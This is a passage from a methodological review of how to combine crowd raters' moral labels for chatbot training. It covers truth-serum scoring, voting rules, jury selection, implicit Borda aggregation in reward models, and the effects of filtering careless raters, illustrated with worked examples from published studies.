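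The first term is the information score. It compares x̄_k, the share of raters who chose label k, with ȳ_k, the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for k (the nth root of the product of n predictions). The second term, the prediction score, compares the rater's own predictions y_m with the actual shares of all the labels. This score is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. The weight α is usually 1.

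For a disputed answer in the running example, suppose the geometric means are 20% for "acceptable" and 80% for "unacceptable":

| Label | Share who chose it | Geometric mean of predictions | Information score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 30% | 20% | ln 1.5 = 0.41 |
| Unacceptable | 70% | 80% | ln 0.875 = −0.13 |

The geometric means of the raters' predictions add up to 100% only if everyone makes the same prediction, so all ten raters must have predicted a 20/80 split. They therefore all get the same prediction score, −0.03. Each of the three dissenters gets a total score of 0.38, and each of the other seven raters gets −0.16.

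With α = 1, the scores always add up to zero. In this example, seven honest people get negative scores because three people dissented, which was more than expected. The scores give people a reason to be honest, but they don't measure how honest each person was. A researcher who removed everyone with a negative score would remove the entire majority.

### Why honesty pays, and when it doesn't

People in the majority don't switch to the surprisingly common answer because they don't know in advance which answer that will be. People's own views are evidence about what others think, so someone who finds an answer acceptable should expect more people to accept it than someone who finds it unacceptable would.

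Suppose everyone initially thinks it equally likely that 60% or 20% of a large group find an answer acceptable. By Bayes' theorem, someone who finds it acceptable should then predict a 50% share, while someone who doesn't should predict 33%. If everyone else is honest, these are the information scores they should expect:

| What the rater thinks | Expected score for saying "acceptable" | Expected score for saying "unacceptable" |
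|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 0.11 | −0.19 |
| Unacceptable | −0.28 | 0.05 |

Both kinds of rater expect to do best by telling the truth. Prelec's general result is that, in a large enough group, honesty is a *Bayes–Nash equilibrium*: nobody can expect to gain by lying while everyone else is honest. The result needs several assumptions:

- Everyone starts with the same beliefs about how opinion might be divided and updates them correctly.
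- People's views are independent once the true division of opinion is fixed.
- People with different views expect different divisions of opinion.
- Everyone tries to maximise their expected score.
- The group is so large that one answer barely changes the shares.

The running example has only ten raters, so the last assumption fails. Mytsyk and colleagues describe a later version, Robust BTS, that works for small groups answering questions with two options.

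The assumptions about beliefs are a bigger problem for moral questions. Raters who grew up in different communities may start with very different ideas about what other people think. On a famous controversy, they may instead all know how opinion is divided. Then they learn nothing new from their own views, their predictions match the actual shares, and both answers have an information score of zero, so raters lose nothing by lying. If a vocal minority leads people to predict that 40% will say "acceptable" when only 30% do, raters who honestly give that answer get an information score of ln(0.30/0.40) = −0.29.

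### Evidence from surveys and language models

People have used the truth serum in artistic judgments, chess, medical diagnosis and political forecasting, according to MIT's *bayesian truth serum* page. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) adds experimental philosophy and surveys about crime, but notes that such studies don't show that the method works, because nobody can compare the answers with the truth.

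That review also finds that researchers often implement the method badly. In a 2012 survey about questionable research practices, John and colleagues told psychologists that the truth serum rewarded honest answers, but also asked them to estimate how many colleagues would not admit to such practices. That question is awkward because honesty is the best strategy only if everyone else is honest.

Some consumer studies have a better standard, because they can compare what people say they would pay with what they do pay. In these studies, truth-serum instructions have had mixed results. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021) describes one study in which they eliminated this gap for only one of the products tested. It also cites a study by Weaver and Prelec in which the truth serum worked better than asking people to swear an oath.

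Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025) applied truth-serum scoring to moral judgments in *Effort-aware Fairness*. They asked people on Prolific about the fairness of AI-assisted decisions, such as predictions of whether a defendant will reoffend, and paid a $5 "Honesty bonus" to the 10% with the highest truth-serum scores. This seems a reasonable way to encourage careful answers, but Prelec's result applies to people who maximise their expected score. When only the top 10% get paid, raters may do better by gambling on an answer that could turn out to be surprisingly common.

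Mytsyk and colleagues used the truth serum to train a language model to stop agreeing with users who are wrong. For each true-or-false question, the user pressed a particular view and the model produced a group of answers, each with a prediction of how the rest of the group would answer. Training reinforced answers with high truth-serum scores, without using the correct answers. After training, the model changed 4% of its answers under pressure, down from 23%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%.

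This is encouraging, and unlike in a moral survey, the researchers could check whether the answers were correct. But all the respondents were copies of one model, so the assumption of shared beliefs is much more plausible than it is for human raters. Mytsyk and colleagues also say that the method recovers the model's beliefs, which may not be correct. It improved accuracy because those beliefs were often correct and the model had been abandoning them.

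*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses a different form of peer prediction to evaluate and train language models. It scores an answer by how much it helps an expert model predict another answer:

score = ln P(other answer | this answer) − ln P(other answer)

An answer chosen by coin toss would score about zero because it doesn't help predict other raters' answers. Dissenters could score well if their answers helped predict other dissenters' answers. But raters who all misread the question in the same way could also score well, because their mistakes would help predict one another.

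### The four raters under each method

The truth serum's prediction score can help identify raters who don't read the questions. If they predict a 50/50 split every time, they score ln 0.5 = −0.69 on a clear item where everyone in a large group agrees. The rater who takes "acceptable" to mean "legal" may also predict badly, if they assume everyone else understands the question the same way. If that rater predicts that 95% will accept a cruel but legal prank and only 5% do, their prediction score is −2.65. But a dissenter who overestimates how many people share their views can get a low prediction score too.

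| Method | Dissenter | Tosses a coin | Always clicks "acceptable" | Takes "acceptable" to mean "legal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated items | Passes | Caught | Missed, unless the wording or buttons change | Missed |
| ARTICLE | Passes if the model learns the view | Often missed | Depends on which label's F1 counts | Missed if the model learns the pattern |
| Reasons that raters review later | Passes, unless they give in to the others | Caught if the reasons are poor | Caught if the reasons are poor | Usually caught |
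| Truth serum | Does well if dissent is surprisingly common | Loses points for bad predictions | Loses points for bad predictions | Loses points for bad predictions |

Each method catches some problems that the others miss. Researchers could repeat items with the buttons switched to find careless raters, then ask the remaining raters to explain a few labels to find those who misread the task. This should cost much less than collecting a reason for every label.

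A rater who passes every test may still have terrible moral views. Suppose a rater thinks it is acceptable for a chatbot to help a landlord reject tenants because of their religion. The rater gives the same answer a month later, explains that owners may do as they like with their property, and correctly predicts that most people will disagree. The label is consistent, honest and based on a correct reading of the question. Researchers who want to exclude it anyway need a moral or political reason.

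## Treating the label as a collective decision

The rater who would help the landlord is presumably excluded because that rater's view shouldn't shape what the chatbot does. That is a decision about whose judgment counts, and arguably every disputed moral label involves one. If so, marking an answer "unacceptable" is a choice made on behalf of the people the chatbot will affect. The choice can be fair or unfair, but it isn't a measurement, so finding the most accurate rater doesn't settle it.

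Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine people's preferences into a collective decision. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that developers should use it to decide who gives feedback on AI systems and how to combine that feedback. They expect this to make the systems fairer and more widely accepted. Someone who believes in moral truth can agree, because a parliament can settle a question by vote without claiming that the vote proves the winning side right.

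### Accuracy and standing

A researcher might give a rater extra weight because the rater is probably right. Raters earn this weight through performance, and those who answer at random should get none. Another reason to give a rater extra weight is that the panel has too few people like them. This weight reflects the rater's standing as a member of the population the chatbot serves, which doesn't depend on how well they judge moral questions.

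Suppose that the seven raters in the running example live in cities, the three dissenters live in the countryside, and the chatbot serves equal numbers of city and rural users. To match the population, each city rater should count as 5/7 ≈ 0.71 votes and each rural rater as 5/3 ≈ 1.67. The disputed answers then tie at 5–5. However, the one-coin model gave the dissenters an accuracy weight of zero, so multiplying the two weights leaves the rural raters with no votes, even though they represent half the population. Any accuracy weight therefore has to come from something other than agreement on disputed answers, such as gold questions about clear cases.

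The effect of reweighting also depends on how well group membership predicts people's views. If only two of the three rural raters dissent and the third dissenter lives in a city, reweighting raises support for "acceptable" from 30% to 40% instead of 50%.

Voting rules in democracies are usually *anonymous*, meaning the result stays the same if two voters swap ballots. Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether AI feedback should follow this norm, since some raters may be more experienced than others. Weighting raters to match the population also breaks anonymity on the panel, but the aim is to give everyone in the population an equal say.

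The choice of rule matters as much as the weights:

| Rule | Support for "unacceptable" | Label for a disputed answer |
|---|---|---|
| One vote each, majority wins | 7 of 10 | Unacceptable |
| Votes weighted to match an evenly divided population | 5 of 10 | Tie |
| One vote each, 80% needed for either label | 7 of 10 | None |
| One rater, drawn at random for each answer, decides | 7 in 10 chance | Unacceptable for 14 of the 20, on average |

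All four rules give the clear answers the same labels. Under a simple majority, the dissenters, who are 30% of the panel, lose all 20 disputed cases. If a randomly drawn rater decided each case, they would win six on average. Conitzer and colleagues discuss such rules, which produce probabilities, and suggest that always giving the same answer to a controversial question may be unfair. But random labels would treat very similar answers differently, which is hard to justify to anyone affected. The 80% rule avoids imposing a contested verdict, but the chatbot still has to do something, so whoever sets its default behaviour makes the decision.

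### A vote of 1.3 million people

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built a system that makes moral decisions by vote. They used data from Moral Machine, a website where visitors choose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. About 1.3 million people had made 18.3 million choices. The method has four steps:

1. Ask people to compare pairs of outcomes. Here, 23 features describe each outcome, such as how many people die and whether they were crossing legally.
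2. Estimate how much weight each voter gives to each feature.
3. Average these weights across all voters.
4. In a new dilemma, choose the outcome that scores highest with the average weights.

For step 2, they assume that voter i prefers outcome x to outcome z with this probability:

P(i prefers x to z) = Φ(β_i · (x − z))

Here β_i is the voter's list of weights. The dot means multiplying each weight by the difference in that feature and adding the results, and Φ converts the total into a probability using the normal distribution. The car would use the system only if it couldn't avoid the dilemma and the law didn't settle what to do.

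Noothigattu and colleagues prove that if a population's preferences follow a model of this kind, all the common voting rules give the same winner. They apply this result to the average from step 3, which describes the whole population as one person whose choices vary at random. But real voters may form opposing camps, and the rules can then give different winners, so the choice of rule can still matter.

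Averaging the weights can also overturn a majority. Suppose seven voters lean towards "unacceptable" with a strength of 1, which means they choose it 84% of the time, and three lean towards "acceptable" with a strength of 3, which means 99.9% of the time. About 59% of the votes would go to "unacceptable". But the average strength is (3 × 3 − 7 × 1)/10 = 0.2 in favour of "acceptable", so the system would choose "acceptable". People who choose more consistently therefore have more influence, even though the average counts every voter equally.

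This seems to have been rare in the Moral Machine data. In 3,000 test dilemmas, the system's choice matched a vote among the individual voter models 98.2% of the time with two possible outcomes and 95.1% with ten. This agreement shows that averaging lost little information, but not that the choices were morally right. The real voters might not even have made the same choices, because each model's 23 weights were estimated from only about 14 comparisons.

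The website's visitors also had no special claim to decide how cars should behave. A later project used the same approach to allocate donated food in Pittsburgh, and its few dozen voters were donors, recipients, volunteers and staff of the charity involved. Many answered up to 100 questions, and models built from their answers predicted about 90% of their choices. These voters had a claim to a say both because they knew the problem, which made their judgments more likely to be accurate, and because they had to live with the result.

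### Choosing a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that requires whoever deploys a model to state whose votes count. The user chooses the makeup of a jury, usually of twelve, by characteristics such as political affiliation, gender or race. The software draws matching raters from the dataset, predicts how each would label a new comment, and takes a majority vote, or an average if the labels are scores. It repeats this with many juries that fit the description, then reports the median verdict and how often the juries disagreed.

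Gordon and colleagues trained the system on 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280. The system combines a language model with software like that used to recommend films. Its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a model that made the same prediction for every rater. A version that knew raters' demographic groups but not their identities was off by 0.81. Group membership accounted for less than a third of the improvement, which is a good reason to model individual jurors instead of assuming that a group shares one opinion.

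The researchers then asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and analysed 16 of the designs. The share of non-white jurors was 2.9 times that in the original dataset, and the share of non-binary jurors was 31.5 times. The new juries changed the verdict on 14% of comments. This is good evidence that the choice of jurors matters, but not that the new verdicts were better.

The software also predicts the jurors' verdicts, usually from about 20 earlier ratings, rather than asking them to vote, and a juror might reject the verdict predicted for them. In the running example, a jury with seven seats for people who think like the dissenters and five for the other camp would find all 20 disputed answers acceptable, even though no one had changed their mind.

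### The vote inside preference learning

Developers often train chatbots on comparisons instead of verdicts. Raters see two answers and choose the better one, and a *reward model* learns to give each answer a score that explains these choices. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual formula, called the Bradley–Terry model, is:

P(a rater prefers a to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

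Here r(a) and r(b) are the scores. The formula assumes that every rater responds to the same scores with some random error, much as Dawid–Skene assumes a single correct label.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that when raters differ in ways that the reward model's inputs don't record, the model ranks answers by their *Borda count*, a voting rule that gives an answer one point each time a voter ranks it above another answer. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

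The proof works because fitting the model adjusts each answer's score until its average predicted win rate equals its actual one. An answer with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank the answers by average win rate, as the Borda count does.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write a white lie to a friend. It could write the lie, suggest a tactful way to tell the truth, or refuse. Ten raters rank these answers as follows, in proportions taken from an example in the paper:

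| Raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six | Lie | Tactful truth | Refusal |
| Three | Tactful truth | Refusal | Lie |
| One | Refusal | Tactful truth | Lie |

With two points for a first choice and one for a second, the tactful truth gets 13 points, the lie 12 and the refusal 5. A reward model trained on these preferences would therefore favour the tactful truth, although six of the ten raters prefer the lie. Solving for the scores shows how this happens:

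| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first answer | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Lie or tactful truth | 60% | 46% |
| Lie or refusal | 60% | 74% |
| Tactful truth or refusal | 90% | 76% |

The model gets every comparison wrong, but its errors for each answer cancel out. For example, the lie wins an average of 60% of its comparisons in both columns.

This result isn't obviously bad, since no rater ranks the tactful truth last. Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over ones that divide people. Critics object that this rewards blandness. Developers who use the standard method have chosen a voting rule, perhaps without realising it.

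Small technical decisions can change the winner, even ones that look like data cleaning. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers first replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice. The reward model then ranks answers by the *Copeland rule*, which counts how many head-to-head contests each answer wins. The lie wins both of its contests by 6–4, so it now comes first.

The result also depends on which answers are included. Without the refusal, the lie beats the tactful truth by 6–4. If the refusal stays in and someone adds two paraphrases of the lie that raters like as much as the original, the lie also comes first, because it then wins 55% of its comparisons and the tactful truth wins 52.5%. This could easily happen by accident, because chatbots often produce many versions of the same answer.

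None of this affects the running example, because the Borda count is the same as a majority vote when there are only two labels.

### How strongly people feel

A comparison records which answer a rater prefers, but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave it out, which saves the majority a little time but may deprive poorer students of their chance to go to college. The researchers also prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone.

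Asking raters how strongly they feel creates a different problem, because they can exaggerate. Conitzer and colleagues describe a rater who thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 while two others think it deserves 6. If all three are honest, the average is 5. The first rater can lower it to 4 by reporting 0. The median prevents this because it is 6 in both cases, but it also ignores how strongly the first rater objects.

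Raters can manipulate rankings too. If two of the six raters who prefer the lie falsely rank the tactful truth last, the lie wins under the Borda count. Crowdworkers seldom know enough about the other votes, or care enough about the result, to try this. An organised group with a stake in the chatbot's behaviour might have both the knowledge and the motive.

Developers can also give more weight to objections. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on data in which raters judged half the comparisons on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. The researchers then trained a model that learns a range of possible scores for each answer, and judged answers by a score near the bottom of that range. This lowered the rate to 13%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness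 fell only from 68% to 66%. The method comes close to giving a veto to whoever objects most strongly, which seems sensible for dangerous requests but would let a few people block any answer they strongly disliked.

### Reasonable rules conflict

Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 people rank three options and three well-known voting rules each choose a different winner. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that no voting rule for ranking three or more options can meet four conditions without making one person a dictator. The rule must work for any set of individual rankings, and it must always produce a consistent collective ranking. If everyone prefers A to B, it must rank A above B, and its ranking of A and B must depend only on how people rank those two.

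The usual response is to give up the last condition, as the Borda count does. Under that method, whether the lie beats the tactful truth depends on where people rank the refusal. Some will find this arbitrary, while others will see those rankings as useful information about compromise.

Majority votes on related yes-or-no questions can also contradict each other. Take the rule that a tweet is hateful if it is derogatory and also targets a demographic group:

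| Rater | Derogatory? | Targets a group? | Hateful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each rater's answers follow the rule linking the two criteria to the conclusion, but the majority's answers break it. The researcher has to decide whether to count votes on the criteria or on the conclusion. Voting can still be useful, but "we took a vote" is an incomplete justification. Researchers should choose the voting method before they see the results, and be able to say why it suits the decision.

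### Majorities that are wrong and votes that are careless

If seven of the ten raters thought a chatbot should help the landlord reject tenants because of their religion, a majority vote would label this acceptable. A fair procedure can produce an unjust result, and its defenders shouldn't have to deny this. They can limit what the vote decides, as Noothigattu and colleagues do by letting legal constraints come first. A developer could similarly rule out religious discrimination and use votes only for the remaining questions. But somebody has to choose these limits, and if they are also put to a vote, a prejudiced majority may reject them.

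Careless votes are a more practical problem. If four raters who vote by coin toss join the running example, the label "unacceptable" falls short of 80% support 31% of the time for a clearly unacceptable answer, which then goes unlabeled. When population weights produce a tie, a single coin-tosser can decide every disputed answer. The weights also magnify carelessness in small groups, because a careless rural rater has 2.3 times the influence of a careless city rater.

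Removing raters who never read the answer doesn't deny them a say, since they haven't expressed a view on it. But competence tests can be used to exclude people, as literacy tests were used against Black voters in the American South. The screening should therefore test only whether raters read and understood the question. The population weights should also be recalculated afterwards, in case the test removed more people from one group than another.

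### Who chooses the voters

Conitzer and colleagues start with the people an AI system will affect. If there are too many to ask, developers could draw a representative sample, as some citizens' assemblies do, or let people elect or appoint others to answer for them. Small children and animals would need someone to represent their interests.

Even so, someone must decide who counts as "affected" and how much weight to give them. The landlord uses the chatbot, but the tenants lose their homes. Fleisig and colleagues object to simple averages partly because a model's decisions affect some people more than others. Tenants could therefore get more votes than landlords, but how many more is a moral question, and letting the same electorate answer it would be circular. Asking the most affected people to do more of the labelling can also burden them without improving the service they receive.

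Gordon and colleagues say the practitioner is responsible for deciding whose voices a model reflects. They also suggest changing the jury with the topic, for example by seating more women when a comment concerns women's issues. Whoever assigns the topics then helps choose the jurors. A question about abortion could be classed as a women's issue, a religious issue or a medical one, and each classification might produce a different verdict.

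Their software can find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its decision, which helps check whether a verdict depends on one or two seats. Someone who wanted a particular verdict could also use it to find a respectable-looking jury that would deliver it, so the seats should be settled before anyone sees how the jurors would vote.

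## Is disagreement carelessness or a difference in values, and whom do filters remove?

Choosing a fair jury or voting rule only makes sense if the jurors have read the question. A 7–3 split alone doesn't show whether the three in the minority disagreed, skimmed the answers or misunderstood the question. Latent-truth models work best if most disagreement is error, and perspectivist methods if most of it is opinion, so the dispute between them is partly factual.

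### Telling the sources of disagreement apart

*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) lists three possible sources of low agreement: an ambiguous task, several valid interpretations, or inconsistent raters. For moral labels, it helps to divide these further. One round of labels can't separate the sources, but further observations can.

| Source of disagreement | If the same rater labels the item again | What removes the disagreement |
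|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | The label often changes if the rater clicks at random, and never changes if they always click the same button | Replacing the rater |
| Ambiguous wording | The label may change if the rater imagines the missing facts differently | Rewriting the item |
| A different reading of the task | The label stays the same | Clarifying the instructions |
| A change of mind | The label switches once and then stays the same | Possibly using only later labels |
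| A difference in values | The label stays the same | None of these |

Raters can be consistent with themselves and still disagree with each other. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) uses Krippendorff's terms for this distinction, calling a rater's self-consistency stability and agreement between raters reproducibility. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two chatbot answers were on a five-point scale. When a pair came back after a long delay, in reverse order, no score moved by more than one point. Random clicking would keep a score within one point only 52% of the time, so these raters weren't guessing. Yet Krippendorff's alpha between raters was only 0.61 for similarity of form and 0.33 for similarity of meaning. They probably had different ideas of what counts as the same meaning, which isn't a moral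 disagreement.

*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) describes the opposite pattern. Raters scored how subjective texts were, and on a subset of 250 texts, the correlations between different raters' first scores ranged from −0.24 to 0.15. When two of the raters scored these texts again, their new scores correlated at 0.68 with each other, but only at 0.58 and 0.42 with their own earlier scores. Raters with stable, opposing views would have matched their own earlier scores better than each other's, so these two had more likely arrived at a shared reading of the scale. Some of the rise in agreement may come from how the researchers chose the texts, since the subset seems to include many on which the first scores were far apart.

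Clearer questions can also reduce disagreement about morally loaded content. Hakimi and colleagues first asked ten people whether each TikTok comment was anti-immigrant, and Fleiss's kappa was only 0.18. After reading the labels, the researchers suspected that people drew the line between criticising a policy and attacking a group in different places. In the next pilot, they asked separately whether each comment referred to immigrants and whether it portrayed them negatively, and alpha for the combined label was 0.49. This wasn't a clean comparison, because the second panel consisted of different people and the researchers had already excluded two of them. But Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned raters to instructions and found an even larger effect of detailed guidelines.

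Homayounirad and colleagues trained language models to predict whether four raters would disagree about the values behind an argument. The best model had an F1 score of 0.80, compared with 0.51 for random guesses. Raters who click at random should disagree with others about equally often on similar texts, so this is evidence that the disagreement wasn't all random clicking. The result doesn't rule out a rater who always clicks "not present", because that rater disagrees on exactly the texts where everyone else sees the value. It also doesn't show whether the disagreement came from ambiguous arguments or from differences in the raters' outlooks.

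### How stable moral judgments are

If a dissenter's verdict expresses a value, they should usually give the same verdict next week. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* by asking people on Prolific which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, the patients differed in details such as the years of life they would gain and their time on the waiting list. Participants judged 60 pairs per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The same six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the details shuffled. The analysis covers the 52 people who answered at least half of the questions.

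Three of the repeated pairs were meant to be easy. On these, over 99% of all answers favoured the same patient, and people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. On three controversial pairs, they gave their usual answer 86% to 88% of the time.

The published averages and standard deviations allow a rough estimate of how often one person would give two different answers to the same question. The table compares this with how often two people would disagree.

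| Controversial pair | Split of all answers | Same person, asked twice, gives different answers | Two different people give different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 63–37 | 21% | 47% |
| Second | 53–47 | 20% | 50% |
| Third | 72–28 | 18% | 40% |

If all the disagreement came from people wavering between the same two answers, the last two columns would be equal. If everyone had a fixed view, people would never disagree with themselves. By this estimate, a little under half of the disagreement comes from wavering, and the rest comes from differences between people that lasted for the two weeks.

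Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session, then compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Models of the same person in two sessions agreed 83% of the time, and models of two different people agreed 78% of the time. These figures make the gap look smaller than it is, because the researchers fitted the between-person models to all of each participant's sessions, which made those models less noisy. Even for artificial participants who always followed one rule, the models agreed only 89% of the time, so the method understates how consistent people are.

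The wavering doesn't look like carelessness. Participants had to confirm each choice and went back to change it less than 2% of the time, so few of the odd answers were misclicks. On the controversial pairs, they took longer over answers that departed from their usual one, averaging 11 to 14 seconds rather than 9 to 10. They also wavered more when their other choices implied that they gave the two patients nearly equal priority. Someone who wasn't reading would have been just as unstable on the easy pairs. But the researchers had discarded sessions with a failed attention check, and 30 of the 82 people they recruited had answered too few questions to be included. The remaining participants were therefore fairly diligent, so the results are weak evidence of how many ordinary crowdworkers are careless.

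Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the experiment on a larger scale. They analysed the 404 of 1,410 participants who passed every attention check and completed at least three of the five sessions. The patients now differed in eight respects, including past violent crimes and how much they drank. Participants departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Someone answering by coin toss would do so 34% to 38% of the time, rather than 50%, because the "usual" answer is whichever one they gave more often. Boerstler and colleagues cite a similar result for dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, in which 8% to 20% of participants reversed their verdict.

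Keswani and colleagues asked whether people were changing their minds or just being inconsistent. The models they fitted to a person's different sessions agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart (a correlation of −0.12), which suggests that some people's priorities did shift. Many participants came to rely on fewer of the patients' characteristics. They may have worked out what they cared about, or grown tired and stopped reading the others.

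About 150 participants were unstable in both their repeated choices and their fitted models. They answered faster than those who were unstable only in their repeated choices, so some may have been careless. However, Keswani and colleagues separated "stable" from "unstable" at the median, so about half the participants would have counted as unstable on each measure no matter how steady they all were. They concede that they can't tell from choices alone why someone changed their answer, and they recommend asking for reasons.

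Interviews about the same kind of decision support this. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), four participants changed their minds while reasoning about whether a characteristic mattered. For two of them, the characteristic was having dependents. Another four said they needed more information. When a question leaves out facts people need, someone can fill them in differently on two occasions and give different answers without any change in values. The question is then at fault.

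These results suggest that using repeated disputed items to detect careless raters can also remove attentive ones. Suppose a company repeats ten items and requires at least nine matching answers. If attentive people give the same answer twice 80% of the time on disputed items, only 38% of them would pass. About 99% would pass with clear items like the easy kidney choices. Repeated clear items are therefore a better test of attention, and disputed ones can be repeated to measure how settled a rater's view is.

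### What group differences show

If raters from different backgrounds give systematically different labels, random clicking is a poor explanation. The *DICES Dataset* (2023) lets researchers look for such differences in judgments about whether a chatbot's behaviour is safe, because it has many ratings per conversation and records each rater's ethnicity, age and gender. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) analyses 1,340 of these conversations, in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into misbehaving. Between 60 and 104 people in the United States or India rated each conversation for harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation and other problems.

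The analysis uses *multilevel models*, which estimate how much a rating depends on the conversation, the individual rater and the rater's demographic groups. These models can also include interactions, where the effect of one characteristic depends on another. For example, suppose 60% of the women in one ethnic group and 60% of the men in another call a conversation unsafe, compared with 40% of the men in the first group and 40% of the women in the second. If the four subgroups are equally large, women and men have the same average, and so do the two ethnic groups, so the difference appears only when gender and ethnicity are considered together. The paper finds that ethnicity, gender and age interact in this way, and that demographic effects also depend on the conversation's content, such as how harmful it is.

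Finding such interactions takes many raters. Dividing 104 people by two genders, three age groups and four ethnic groups leaves only about four people in the average subgroup. Multilevel models pull the estimates for small subgroups towards the overall average, so one unusual person has less effect on a subgroup's estimate.

Even a reliable difference between groups doesn't prove that their values differ. Carelessness may be more common in one group if its members were recruited through a different platform, and raters in two countries may understand the word "unsafe" differently. To rule these explanations out, researchers would have to check that the difference remains among raters who pass the same tests of attention and understanding.

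A real difference between groups can also explain very little of the disagreement among raters. Suppose that 60% of older raters and 45% of younger ones call an answer unsafe, with equal numbers in each group. The gap is 15 percentage points, but age accounts for only about 2% of the variance in these labels. Guessing each rater's label from their age would be right 57.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for always guessing "unsafe".

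Inferring an individual's view from a group average is called the ecological fallacy. Orlikowski and colleagues used the term in the title of a 2023 paper on annotation, where they also wrote that modelling label variation "goes beyond sociodemographics". In 2025, they published a paper on training language models to predict how individuals perceive a text. Homayounirad and colleagues, who cite the 2023 paper, report that using demographic information to predict labels has had mixed results. This fits the jury experiment by Gordon and colleagues, in which knowing raters' demographic groups helped much less than modelling each rater individually.

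Weak demographic effects don't show that the remaining disagreement is carelessness, because two people of the same age, gender and ethnicity can hold opposite views about lying and keep them for years. Demographic data can help show that some disagreement isn't random, but they can't show how much of the rest is sincere.

### Whom the filters remove

The most direct evidence on filters comes from Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*. They needed datasets in which every careless rater's labels were still available and someone had marked who the careless raters were. They used two:

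| | DICES-350 | Mechanical Turk survey |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Safety of chatbot conversations | Workers' opinions about their crowdwork |
| Items, each labelled by everyone | 350 | 16 |
| Scale | 3 points | 7 points |
| Raters | 123 | 207 |
| Raters marked as careless | 19 (15%) | 40 (19%) |

The researchers gave every rater three scores: MACE competence, CrowdTruth worker quality, and average Cohen's kappa with the other raters. For each score, they removed a few of the lowest-scoring raters, then gradually more, and compared the results with removing raters at random.

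They first measured accuracy, the share of raters whom a filter correctly sorts into careless and genuine. A filter that removes nobody already sorts 85% of the DICES raters and 81% of the survey raters correctly. Each removal raises accuracy if the rater is careless and lowers it otherwise, so a filter does better than no filter only if more than half of the raters it removes are careless. In the survey, no filter achieved this at any setting. With DICES, MACE and kappa did better than no filter when they removed fewer than 10% of the raters, and they did best at 2% to 4% (two to five people). CrowdTruth soon did worse than no filter.

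The filters also changed the average labels. Fleisig and colleagues compared each item's average label after filtering with its average among raters who had not been flagged for any problem. Every method eventually widened the gap between the two averages. In the survey, the gap hardly changed when a filter removed fewer than 5% of raters, but it grew when the filter removed more. In DICES, the gap grew fastest under CrowdTruth, which also reduced the variety of labels the most. The researchers therefore recommend removing fewer than 5% of raters on the basis of their labels.

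At that setting, a filter can remove at most six people from DICES and ten from the survey. The recommendation limits the harm that filters do, but even a perfect filter would leave 13 of the 19 careless raters in DICES and 30 of the 40 in the survey.

The filters miss so many careless raters because most of them resemble other raters. Fleisig and colleagues calculated the *entropy* of each person's labels, which is zero for someone who always gives the same label and highest for someone who uses all the labels equally often. Most careless raters had ordinary entropy and scores. Those who stood out, mainly in DICES, had very low entropy because they gave nearly the same answer every time.

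To see how this affects each filter, the researchers simulated two kinds of careless rater. All three filters were good at detecting raters who clicked at random. CrowdTruth and kappa failed on both datasets to detect raters who always gave the dataset's most common answer. MACE found all of these raters in DICES but failed on the survey, where most questions had the same most common answer. MACE treated that answer as correct, so the raters who always gave it appeared perfectly competent.

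The same thing can happen in the running example. Suppose an eleventh rater clicks "unacceptable" on all 40 answers without reading them. On average, this rater's labels match another rater's 60% of the time, while a dissenter's match 57.5% of the time. A filter that removes the raters with the lowest match rates would therefore remove all three dissenters before the careless rater.

Kappa failed in the simulations, although by its formula it should do better. Someone who always gives the same answer scores exactly zero against anyone whose answers vary, while each dissenter would average 0.34. One possible reason for the failure is that the artificial raters all gave the same answer and so agreed perfectly with each other.

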